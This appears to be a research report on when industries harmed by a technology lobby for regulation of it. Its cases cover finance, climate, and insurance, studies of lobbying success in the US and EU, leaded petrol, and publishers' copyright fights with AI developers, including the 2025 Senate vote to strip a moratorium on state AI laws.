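Financial firms also ask for rules against each other. The Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell securities. That March, Winthrop Aldrich, the new head of Chase National Bank, called for a strict separation that would also bind private firms such as J. P. Morgan. The economist Alexander Tabarrok argued in 1998 that Chase's allies, the Rockefellers, were using the law to break up the Morgans' business. Tabarrok's argument may explain why the Act covered private firms. It explains the separation itself less well, because Senator Carter Glass had proposed that before Aldrich spoke, and thousands of bank failures and a Senate investigation of bankers' conduct increased support for it.

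Rivals can help a regulator because they understand the business. In 2003 large American banks told regulators that proposed capital rules for mortgages were too strict. The companies that insured those mortgages, and would lose money if borrowers defaulted, replied that the rules were too lenient. According to Pagliari and Young, the insurers' data were more detailed than the banks' and covered a longer period, and the Federal Reserve stopped considering a concession.

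Disagreement within the financial industry also gave the CFTC more freedom in writing rules under Dodd-Frank. It proposed barring clearinghouses from requiring more than $50 million in capital from firms that wanted to join. Dealers wanted a minimum of $300 million or even $1 billion, which would have kept smaller competitors out. Hedge funds and some brokers supported the $50 million limit, and the CFTC kept it. Pagliari finds that regulators generally kept to their proposals when the industry was split and backed down when it was united. But Congress had also intervened in the cases where they backed down most, so his comparison cannot isolate the effect of industry unity.

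In 2025 the banks themselves wanted protection from a rival product, stablecoins. These are digital tokens that people can hold instead of a bank deposit, and that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 prohibited issuers from paying interest on them. Banks then complained that crypto exchanges could still pay customers "rewards" for holding the tokens, and warned that customers could move up to $6.6 trillion out of bank deposits. In January 2026 a Senate committee postponed work on a wider crypto bill after Coinbase, a large exchange, withdrew its support, partly over proposed limits on rewards.

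The banks were the harmed industry here, as they are in AI-enabled attacks. They had a public argument as well as a private one, because banks have less to lend if deposits leave. But a ban on rewards mainly makes stablecoins less attractive to savers, and does little to ensure that an issuer can repay everyone who wants their money back.

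## Owners of threatened property and makers of replacements: climate

Climate change threatens much valuable property, and the theory of asset revaluation predicts that the owners of this property will increasingly fight for lower emissions. So far most of them have asked for public money, raised their prices or done nothing. Firms that sell replacements for fossil fuels have lobbied harder for climate policy than these owners have. The firms helped win a large vote in California in 2010 but lost a larger fight in Congress in 2025.

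### Dutch homeowners

Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026), in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation*, chose the Netherlands to test the prediction because they thought exposed owners there were especially likely to organise. Dutch households have large mortgages, so losses from a fall in house prices could spread to the banks. The state regulates housing closely, and non-profit associations own more than a quarter of all homes, so the government has many ways to act. The Dutch central bank was also early to measure what floods and storms could cost lenders, publishing a stress test in 2017. If exposed owners did not campaign for emission cuts in the Netherlands, they would probably not do so in most other places.

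The study first adds up the assets and debts of each group with a stake in housing. It then traces how damage to a house could pass from the owner to the bank and the insurer, and from them to foreign investors and the state. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach put the damage at €36 billion to €91 billion by 2050, using figures from a Dutch government calculator and assuming strong climate change and no new protective measures. The least certain item is sinking soil, which cracks foundations and could cost from €9 billion to €54 billion. Climate change makes the sinking worse but is not its only cause.

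| Owners | Homes | Value in 2023 | Debt | Damage by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupiers | 4.7 million | €2,140bn | €790bn | €22–55bn |
| Housing associations | 2.3 million | €401bn | €98bn | €10–25bn |
| Private landlords | 1.2 million | €376bn | about €100bn | €4–11bn |

Even the high estimate averages less than €12,000 per owner-occupied home, while the average owner has about €287,000 in home equity. But the losses are very uneven. The Dutch financial markets regulator expects severe foundation damage to affect about 120,000 owner-occupier households, about 25,000 of which currently have too little income or home equity to borrow for repairs.

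Banks face less risk than property owners because they lose money only if a borrower defaults, and they can earn interest on loans for repairs. Insurers are more directly exposed than banks, but they rarely cover floods from a breach in the main dykes. The International Monetary Fund estimated that a repeat of the 2021 floods in Limburg, with heavier rain, would cost five large insurers about €180 million, which they could absorb.

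Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach compared four policies: doing nothing, forcing owners to protect their buildings, making sellers disclose climate risks, and paying for protection with public money. Disclosure divided the groups exposed to these risks. ABN AMRO, ING and Rabobank's *Climate change and the Dutch housing market* proposed a climate label in every property advertisement and valuation, because lenders want to know which houses are risky. The homeowners' association, Vereniging Eigen Huis, objected that labels would penalise people for hazards they could not control.

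Both sides could agree on subsidies. In 2024 an official advisory council proposed that the state spend €12 billion by 2035 to help homeowners repair foundations. The homeowners' association, large investors, housing associations, banks and insurers then formed a coalition to campaign for public money. The push for deeper emission cuts came mainly from centre-left parties, environmental groups, the central bank and parts of industry, and none of the coalition's members led it. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach conclude that asset owners protect their assets rather than the planet.

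Owners of threatened property may even have a reason to play down the danger, because publicising it can lower the property's price long before any new policy protects it. Dutch financial firms and the government's adviser on flood protection set up an initiative called NL AAA-Climate Resilient, partly to persuade foreign investors that the country can cope with rising seas.

The Dutch case is a weak test of Colgan and colleagues' prediction that politics will be fiercest when owners could lose everything. On these figures, most Dutch owners would lose a few per cent of their wealth by 2050, and the calculator assumes no major rise in sea level before then. The study is therefore good evidence of what owners do about moderate losses, but little evidence of what they would do if whole towns became worthless.

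Repair bills may also understate the loss, because buyers might avoid risky areas. DutchNews (2024) cites a warning from the property research firm Calcasa that climate change could reduce Dutch house values by €325 billion, over three times the study's highest damage estimate. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach inferred the groups' positions from published documents rather than interviews, and call this part of their analysis preliminary.

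Larger losses might not change the owners' strategy, though. A subsidy for foundations helps a Dutch homeowner whatever other countries do, whereas Dutch emission cuts protect the house only if most of the world cuts emissions too. Owners would have more reason to demand limits on a technology if their own government could control the source of the damage.

### Insurers and the bills meant to help them

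American insurers have larger and more immediate losses. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 alone cost them roughly $30 billion. An insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever caused the damage in its customer's place, a right called subrogation. Frith (2025), in *Insurer Subrogation Claims*, urges insurers to use this right against large greenhouse gas emitters. She notes that insurers and experts have recognised the risks of climate change since the early 1990s, but that the industry has been slow to respond.

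In 2025 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to make such suits easier with SB 222, a bill that would have let victims of climate disasters sue oil companies and could have helped insurers recover some of what they had paid out. Three insurance associations opposed it, according to United Policyholders' *As disaster losses mount, US insurers continue betting on adaptation* (2025). One of them represented State Farm, Allstate and other companies with customers in the burned areas. The bill failed in committee, with five of the seven votes it needed. The insurers' opposition was probably not decisive, since LAist's *How labor killed a bill to let California wildfire victims sue* (2025) mainly credits construction unions, whose members feared for their jobs at refineries.

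Wiener tried again in 2026 with SB 982, under which the state's attorney general would sue oil companies and use the money partly to reimburse residents for higher insurance costs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 982 (Wiener)* (2026) lists the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies and two associations of commercial property owners among the bill's opponents. Many of those owners presumably pay more for insurance because of fires and floods, yet their associations sided with the oil industry. Von Kaenel's *Wiener weakens climate liability bill to clear key Calif. Senate hurdle* (2026) reports that Wiener weakened the bill to get it through the Judiciary Committee, which passed it by 9 votes to 2. The Senate's insurance committee rejected it the next day.

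Insurers have also supported oil companies at the Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Suncor and ExxonMobil over the local costs of climate change. In May 2026 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026) and two other associations, which together represent most American insurers and reinsurers, filed a brief for the companies. They argued that federal law blocks such suits and that unpredictable liability would make energy companies very hard to insure. The court heard the case on 5 October 2026, and KSUT expected no ruling for several months (*Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026). The decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026).

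These disputes are about who pays for damage, so an insurer could oppose the suits and still want lower emissions, but the brief shows no sign of that. It defends the federal government's refusal to join some climate agreements as a judgement that "stricter regulations do not always serve broader U.S. interests".

Insurers take this position partly because oil companies are their customers. United Policyholders cites estimates that insurers collected more than $20 billion in premiums from fossil fuel businesses in 2022 and hold hundreds of billions of dollars in related investments. Another reason is that lawsuits are slow. When Hawaii considered a similar bill, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told legislators that suing oil companies would be "complex, lengthy and expensive" (Rahim 2026, *Insurers warn about climate lawsuits against fossil fuel industry*).

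Perhaps more important, insurers can recover the money from their own customers. Many have raised premiums by 30 to 50 per cent or more in recent years, or left the riskiest markets. The average American homeowner now pays nearly $2,370 a year, 70 per cent more than in late 2019, according to eMarketer's *States target fossil fuel companies as insurance costs climb*. Insurers may also profit from the danger. The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimates that helping customers adapt could add more than $70 billion a year to the industry's growth. Homeowners now bear the loss, and in December 2025 some in Washington state sued oil companies over their premiums.

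Since 2017 several large European insurers, including AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re, have stopped covering many coal projects. Oil and gas companies are also finding insurance harder to buy. The associations' brief quotes the accounting firm KPMG as saying that some insurers that used to offer energy companies more than $100 million of cover now offer $20 million or less, partly because of climate concerns and the risk of lawsuits.

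Insurers' refusals to cover mines and power stations are the best evidence that insurers can restrain a dangerous industry, because a project that cannot get insurance may not get a loan either. However, a refusal is a business decision that the insurer can reverse, and another insurer may take the customer. It is also as much a way for the insurer to avoid future claims as a form of climate policy.

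### Investors, fishermen and ski resorts

In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20, a group of major economies, in support of the Paris Agreement on climate change. Colgan and colleagues took the letter as a sign that the financial industry might become a strong lobby for lower emissions.

The next few years seemed to support them. In 2021 banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Then some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law. Many big banks left, first in the United States and then in Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). The remaining members voted to close the alliance, which shut in October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). A similar initiative for asset managers had suspended its work earlier that year, soon after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, withdrew.

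Even at their peak, these alliances mostly dealt with their members' own lending and investment, and were not campaigns for a law. Their collapse still shows how weak the members' commitment was. A bank can sell a loan or let it expire long before climate change damages what it financed, so banks had little to lose by leaving, and they faced immediate political and legal risk if they stayed.

Californian crab fishermen sued fossil fuel companies in 2018, after warmer seas had led to long closures of the Dungeness crab fishery and cost them income. They wanted a state court to hear the case, but in November 2023 a judge ruled that it belonged in federal court. The fishermen dropped it six weeks later, according to the Climate Litigation Database. They kept the right to sue again, but after five years of litigation they had won neither compensation nor a limit on emissions.

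Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach say ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, even though the resorts depend on snow and cannot move. The two cite research by Valentina Ausserladscheider on the Austrian Alps, where resorts have kept building ski infrastructure. The Canadian resort of Whistler was an exception. In 2018 its mayor called on oil companies to help pay for climate damage, and companies from Alberta responded by staying away from a conference in British Columbia. This could discourage other resorts with oil executives among their guests from speaking out.

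### Subsidies that create a lobby

Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (*Science*, 2015) that climate policy can also gain business support by creating firms that depend on it. Many economists would start with a carbon price, which charges polluters for each tonne they emit. That gives existing companies an immediate reason to oppose the policy, while the firms that would gain from it are small or don't exist yet.

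Meckling and colleagues propose starting with subsidies and other support for clean energy. This support creates manufacturers, installers and investors who want the market to keep growing, and who will later back a carbon price because it raises their competitors' costs. CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis*, a University of California summary of their article, describes this as "carrots buy sticks". The support may cost more per tonne of carbon than a tax would, but it changes who lobbies on later policies. Nina Kelsey, who co-wrote the article, had already found the same "green spiral" in the CFC talks.

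### Proposition 23

In November 2010, Californians voted on Proposition 23, a ballot measure that two Texas oil refiners had helped to launch. It would have suspended the state's 2006 climate law, AB 32, until unemployment stayed at or below 5.5 per cent for a full year. AB 32 required the state to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Unemployment was then about 12 per cent, and it had stayed at or below 5.5 per cent for four consecutive quarters only three times since 1980, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *California's Proposition 23* (2010), so the suspension could have lasted for years.

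Voters rejected the measure by 61 per cent to 39. The losing side called the result "a victory for Wall Street over Main Street", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 23 campaign concedes defeat* (2010). The measure's opponents had raised $31 million and outspent the refiners by three to one, the newspaper reported in *Prop. 23 battle marks new era in environmental politics* (2010). Much of the money came from people with a stake in clean technology, including the venture capitalists John Doerr and Vinod Khosla. The environmental group NRDC counted more than $9 billion that venture capitalists had put into clean-technology companies since the law passed.

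Here businesses did offset the oil industry's money, and they were defending an actual limit on emissions. Most of their investments came after the law, so the policy had created some of its own defenders, as Meckling's argument predicts.

The money's effect on the vote is harder to judge. Some donors, such as Bill Gates and several conservation groups, were not simply protecting investments. The campaign had 3,200 volunteers, and its supporters included the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state. E2 (2016), a business group that helped build the campaign, stressed the advantage of asking people to vote no. Californians were not simply approving whatever their government did, since on the same day they made it harder for the legislature to raise fees. The margin was 22 points, so the law might well have survived if the campaign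 had spent less.

### The 2025 tax-credit cuts

Congress tried the same approach on a much larger scale with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make them. Supporters hoped the money would build a lasting coalition. The Roosevelt Institute's *Industrial Policy Synergies*, for example, argued that climate policy needed backing from both parties and could earn it by making clean technology cheap.

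Much of the investment did go to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Clean-energy companies also lobbied for the credits, and Ford and General Motors lobbied for the electric-car credit. But in July Congress cut the credits as part of a large tax bill, which only two Republicans opposed in the final House vote. The credit for buyers of new electric cars ended on 30 September 2025. Wind and solar projects could qualify only if they started construction by July 2026 or were running by the end of 2027.

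The lobbying may have limited the damage. Grid batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants kept their tax credits into the 2030s, and the Senate removed a proposed new tax on some wind and solar projects shortly before it voted. But many Republicans already favoured nuclear power, so clean-energy lobbying does not explain everything that survived.

Several things worked against the companies. Ending the credits saved the government hundreds of billions of dollars over ten years, which helped pay for tax cuts that Republicans wanted more than the credits. A representative with a battery factory in the district could vote to save its credits only by voting against the whole bill, and therefore against the president. The coalition was also young. After three years, many of the new plants had been announced but were not yet open, so they had few workers to write to Congress.

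### How the two routes compare

The owners of threatened property mostly campaigned for subsidies or against lawsuits, and none of their efforts described here produced a limit on emissions. Clean-energy firms organised for policies that would enlarge their market, and a limit on emissions does that. This difference supports Matthew Paterson's view that makers of substitutes are the stronger counterweight.

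Clean-energy businesses were better at defending climate policy than at creating it. California passed its law before most of the investment arrived, and the federal credits created many of the firms that later lobbied for them. In both cases politicians had to act before the policy had built its full coalition. It is unclear how a government would start this process for a technology that has no substitute to subsidise.

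California's climate policy has lasted much longer. In 2016 the state set a stricter emissions target for 2030, and in 2025 it extended its market in emission permits to 2045. Congress cut short the federal tax credits for electric cars and for new wind and solar farms after three years. One likely reason for the difference is that a limit on emissions costs the treasury little, and selling permits raises money, whereas a tax credit is an obvious place to look for savings. But Democrats also controlled California's legislature throughout, while control of Congress changed hands, so the comparison cannot show how much the type of policy mattered.

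Subsidies can attract support from polluters too. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes how carbon-intensive industries that can clean up their production have joined green groups in demanding more public spending on climate. This splits the fossil fuel coalition, which is valuable in itself. But a company that supports climate policy because the government pays for its new equipment has not agreed to limit its emissions, and may oppose a limit if the payments stop.

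## Whether a change of sides causes regulation

A company that begins to support a rule shortly before it passes may have helped to pass it, or may have expected it to pass and wanted to influence the details.

The two explanations predict different sequences. If business support causes regulation, firms should change sides while the rule still looks unlikely. Politicians who had held back should then support it, and similar proposals without business support should usually fail. If the threat of regulation causes business support, a credible threat should come first, firms should put most of their effort into softening the rule, and the rule should pass whether or not they support it. To tell the two apart, it therefore matters more when a rule began to look likely than when it passed.

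### The order of events in the four cases

| Business support | What came before it | What came after it | Most likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont backs a treaty on CFCs, 1986 | Threat of strict American rules | First treaty, 1987 | Followed the threat |
| DuPont and ICI invest in substitutes, 1987–1990 | First treaty | Agreement on a full phase-out, 1990 | Helped to tighten the rules |
| Philip Morris backs tobacco regulation, 2000 | Executives decide that some regulation is inevitable | Tobacco Act, 2009 | Made passage easier |
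| Retailers ask for lower card fees, before 2010 | No rule in prospect | Financial crisis, then the Durbin amendment | Precondition |
| Clean-technology investors defend California's climate law, 2010 | Climate law, 2006 | Voters keep the law | Followed the law, then helped to defend it |

Only the retailers clearly asked for a rule before one was likely, and they waited years until a crisis led to a bill they could amend. The states that won the tobacco settlement also moved early, but they were governments accountable to voters. Climate-exposed owners mostly never changed sides, and they won no limit on emissions. That fits the idea that business support matters, though a limit could have failed for many other reasons.

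The best evidence that industry support can cause regulation is that Britain softened its position on the ozone treaty only after ICI did. But ICI had invested in substitutes because a first treaty already existed.

Both explanations can be true of the same event. In 1986 strict American rules looked likely, while a treaty that also bound European producers was much less certain. DuPont could have been reacting to the expected American rules and still have made the treaty more likely.

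### How often lobbying changes American policy

Four cases cannot show how often a business counterweight succeeds. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to measure lobbying success in general. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues before the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. To find typical issues, they sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The issues ranged from famous ones, such as trade with China, to obscure ones, such as payments to social workers in nursing homes.

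Over four years, policy stayed the same on 58 of the 98 issues, changed modestly on 13 and changed significantly on 27.

Having more resources made little difference to which side won. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the opposing sides on each issue by lobbying budgets, campaign donations, former officials on the payroll and several other resources. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource. One reason is that a strong campaign for change tends to attract a strong defence. On 12 issues the side that wanted change had far greater resources overall, and policy changed on five of them, about the same rate as in the whole sample. On seven issues the defenders of existing policy had far greater resources, and they lost only one.

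In a statistical model that held other factors constant, resources had a modest effect. A challenger at the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents had a 32 per cent chance of winning some change within two years, compared with 17 per cent for one at the 20th percentile. After four years there was no clear effect.

Businesses were on opposing sides of most of the issues. Conflict between a harmed industry and one that benefits is therefore common in Washington, and most such fights probably don't end in a new law. The presence of business allies alone is a poor predictor of regulation, though a campaign might have done even worse without them.

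The White House had a much larger effect than money. When the administration wanted change, the predicted chance that existing policy would survive for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When the administration defended existing policy, the challengers' chance of success fell from 24 to 6 per cent. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, so these figures probably overstate their influence. Still, the figures fit the two climate fights in which clean-energy firms defended a policy. California's governor supported the firms in 2010, and the president opposed them in 2025.

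### When American business is united

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith studied issues on which most American businesses agreed, which he identified from the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce. According to a review by Wilson (2001), Smith found that business tends to lose when it is united and to win when it is less cohesive. Issues that unite business, such as labour law, also tend to unite unions and public interest groups against it, but business has no serious opposition on many technical issues.

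Smith's finding provides little direct evidence about whether a split between industries helps the beneficiary industry. The "less cohesive" category covers many issues on which a few firms want something and the rest of business pays no attention, which is different from two industries fighting each other. Wilson also thinks that the book relies too heavily on some of its statistics, because public opinion and pro-business policy are hard to measure.

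*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), a later analysis of the 98 issues, found that businesses facing opposition were less likely than citizen groups to get what they wanted. On the rare issues where nobody opposed them, businesses did much better than other unopposed groups. A harmed industry might therefore make more difference as the first organised opponent on a neglected issue than where campaigners are already fighting.

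Many harmed firms may never lobby for regulation, because their lobbyists are busy with other issues. Hart (2003), in *Business Is Not an Interest Group*, cites a study in which airline lobbyists reported spending 75 to 95 per cent of their time on issues that affected only their own firm, or their own and one other. Hart also argues that companies change positions more easily than membership groups do, because business conditions vary more than members' commitments. If so, firms should change sides fairly often and be able to change back fairly easily.

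### Lobbying in the European Union

Defenders of existing policy do less well in the European Union. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by businesses, citizen groups and others. The officials placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the fallback, meaning what would happen if the law failed. Dür and colleagues then scored each group:

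success = distance from the group's ideal to the fallback − distance from its ideal to the outcome

In a dispute over tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted to keep the existing targets (0 on the scale), which was also the fallback. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the outcome was about 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

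Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of businesses gained and 44 per cent lost. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the 36 per cent of businesses that wanted no change could not score above zero. But the main results held when Dür and colleagues left out every group that wanted no change.

Disagreement among businesses doesn't explain their poor results. With other factors held constant, businesses scored about 29 points below citizen groups when business was largely united, and about 21 points below them when it was divided. However, these averages cannot show whether a business ally helped the citizen groups, because when two industries disagree, one may gain what the other loses.

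The study also begins too late to observe most triggers, because an industry that persuaded the Commission to act would have done so before the first measurement. The Commission rarely proposes a law it expects to fail, and of 125 proposals from 2008, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the stage before a proposal, and that a group can get what it wants through luck. In their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, they conclude, more mildly, that business is no more influential than other interests.

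Heike Klüver (2012) found in *Die Macht der Informationen* that lobbying success depended on the information supplied by a whole coalition, not by any one group. According to Dür and colleagues, her book *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) found that businesses and other groups were about equally successful, and that business could do quite well at shaping the Commission's plans early on.

If Klüver is right, a harmed industry helps most when it knows something its allies don't, as the mortgage insurers did when they argued with American banks over capital rules. Extra allies alone seem to add little. Dür and colleagues found no benefit from having more groups on a side, and Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak link between a side's size and its success.

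### What a test of a trigger would need

These studies recorded which side each group took and who won. To test whether a change of sides triggered a rule, a researcher would also need to know when each firm switched and how likely the rule seemed just before and after. The researcher would also need to compare the rule with similar proposals on which no firm switched. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't tell a firm that joined a winning campaign late from a firm that made the campaign win.

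When lobbying on an issue lasts for many years, some firm will probably change its position before any law that eventually passes, whether or not the change helped cause the law. It is therefore easy to mistake a change of sides for a trigger. On 62 of the 98 American issues, lobbying had started before the study's first two-year period and continued after it.

In the American figures, most efforts to change policy fail for at least four years, even when their supporters have plenty of money. Judging by this base rate, a new business ally is unlikely to be enough to pass a law soon, but one may still have been decisive in a particular case.

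### Leaded petrol and thalidomide

Leaded petrol is a clearer example of an industry changing sides. From the 1920s refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. General Motors co-founded the company that sold the additive and kept its stake until 1962. In early 1970, as stricter limits on other exhaust gases approached, General Motors called for unleaded petrol. Congress passed those limits in the Clean Air Act at the end of the year, and carmakers met them largely with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. In 1973 the EPA ordered larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, in time for the first cars with converters.

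Carmakers' support for unleaded petrol came before the EPA's rule and gave the agency a practical reason to act. But carmakers needed unleaded petrol because of regulation of other pollutants, much as the first ozone treaty gave chemical companies a reason to want a second. Their need also explains only part of the outcome, because the EPA separately restricted lead in the remaining leaded petrol to protect health, over the objections of refiners and additive makers. Leaded petrol for road vehicles remained legal until 1996.

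Carmakers joined environmentalists again in one of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. This time they wanted less sulphur in petrol, and oil refiners were the main opponents. The EPA adopted the rule at the end of the Clinton administration, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. Baumgartner and colleagues credit much of this to a report that found cleaner fuel would reduce emissions far more than alternatives such as redesigned engines, and refiners had trouble arguing against it. The carmakers presumably welcomed a solution that another industry would pay for.

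Congress passed the 1962 drug law without a comparable business ally. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by the summer of 1962 opponents had badly weakened his bill. That July, newspapers reported that a reviewer at the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously in October. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it, but left out the limits on drug patents that Kefauver had wanted.

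A disaster can therefore take the place of a business ally, at least when a bill is ready. Thalidomide's victims were easy to see and their injuries had one obvious cause, whereas lead did its damage slowly and no single event revealed it. A business ally may matter more for dangers like lead, though two cases are too few to establish that.

### Industries that left no record

Historians are more likely to write about an industry that helped win a famous law than about one that stayed silent. Baumgartner and colleagues complain that much of what people believe about lobbying comes from "captivating examples that simply are not representative". The fights over CFCs, tobacco, finance and climate are also famous, so they may not be representative either.

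Studying mostly successful campaigns can exaggerate the effect of campaigning. Suppose that 100 dangerous technologies each harm some industry. In 20 cases the industry campaigns for limits, and governments adopt them in eight (40 per cent). In the other 80 the industry stays silent, and governments still adopt limits in 16 (20 per cent). A historian who studies the eight successful campaigns and only two of the failed ones will find a success rate of 80 per cent, with no silent cases for comparison. Even the difference between 40 and 20 per cent could overstate the effect of campaigning if industries campaign only where a rule already has a good chance.

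Random samples solve only part of the problem. Baumgartner and colleagues sampled from issues that lobbyists named, so an industry that suffered losses and never hired a lobbyist had little chance of being included. Dür and colleagues started with 125 proposals but could not complete interviews on 55 of them, in some cases because nobody had lobbied.

Evidence of why companies stayed silent occasionally comes out by accident. The cigarette companies' files, for example, showed how Philip Morris had silenced makers of nicotine gum and patches. No court case has opened the files of the farm groups and fishing fleets that ozone loss threatened, so it is unclear whether they considered a campaign and decided against it or never thought of one.

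## Publishers, musicians and film companies against AI developers

Many publishers, record labels and film studios have sued AI developers, so their dispute is well documented. Developers copied huge amounts of these companies' copyrighted work to train AI models. The companies say developers took the work without paying, and that the models now produce articles, songs and pictures that compete with it.

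The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had taken work worth billions of dollars and used it to build "substitutive products" (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The Chicago Tribune sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025, claiming that its summaries reduced the newspaper's traffic and revenue (Copyhype, *Friday's Endnotes*, 2025). Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator, over pictures of their characters. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025) counted 60 American copyright cases against AI companies by that month. Rights holders filed eight more in November 2026 alone (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

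### How much they have lost

Some of the best evidence on traffic comes from the Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, where people might have clicked on fewer results anyway, so the summaries probably explain only part of the gap.

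The best-known figures for music and film are forecasts from a 2024 study for CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties. The study estimated that AI put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028, and 21 per cent of the income of people who work in film and television, with combined losses of €22 billion over five years. CISAC's members have an interest in a high estimate. Worldwide revenue from recorded music was still growing in 2024, by 4.8 per cent according to the record companies' federation.

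Much of the loss is therefore still expected rather than measured. This may have helped these industries organise, because they began campaigning while they still had the money to do so.

### The developers' defence

In the United States, developers mainly rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, and the two most disputed in these cases are whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Developers argue that a model learns patterns from a book instead of republishing it, and that AI creates new markets, including tools for artists.

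In September 2026, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York Times case, telling the court that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". It also argued that compulsory payment would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026). The copyright scholar Matthew Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the department treats training separately from a model's output, so in its view training could be lawful even if some of the output infringes copyright. The Times replied that AI companies and creators can both thrive if the companies pay.

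In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether a flood of competing AI-generated books should count against a fair use defence. William Alsup, in a case that authors brought against the AI developer Anthropic, dismissed the worry and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria, in a similar case against Meta, thought that such flooding could often defeat the defence. He ruled for Meta anyway, because the authors had offered almost no evidence that it was happening. Better figures on lost sales could therefore decide later cases.

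Foreign courts have also split. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) describes two rulings from the same month. A Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno, finding that its model contained copies of German songs. The Delhi High Court ruled for OpenAI, making a preliminary finding that ChatGPT's answers did not substitute for an Indian news agency's articles.

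### The Senate vote of July 2025

The main test of these industries' political influence was a fight over state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have applied to states that took money from a $500 million broadband programme, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. The investor Marc Andreessen and other Trump allies in Silicon Valley wanted the ban.

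Nashville's music industry had a stake in the ban on state AI laws because it had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which prohibits using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, warned that the ban would block the Act. She then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Its language was meant to protect child-safety laws and the ELVIS Act.

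On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the compromise. She joined another Republican, Susan Collins, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, in proposing an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after four the next morning by 99 votes to 1.

The fight was less one-sided than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat supported the amendment, it needed only four Republican votes. Two Republicans were already sponsoring it. Others had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the ban had also made some conservatives reluctant to vote for the whole bill.

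Blackburn's change of mind was more important. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He insisted that it protected artists and blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language". One likely problem was that the exemptions excluded laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a developer might still have been able to challenge the ELVIS Act.

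Musicians therefore had a reason to distrust the deal, and so did child-safety groups. Senator Blackburn had objected to the original ban partly because it threatened state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). After the vote, she spoke of her work with state and federal legislators, parents and Tennessee's "creative community" (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). State officials were also powerful opponents. According to her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors spoke out against the ban.

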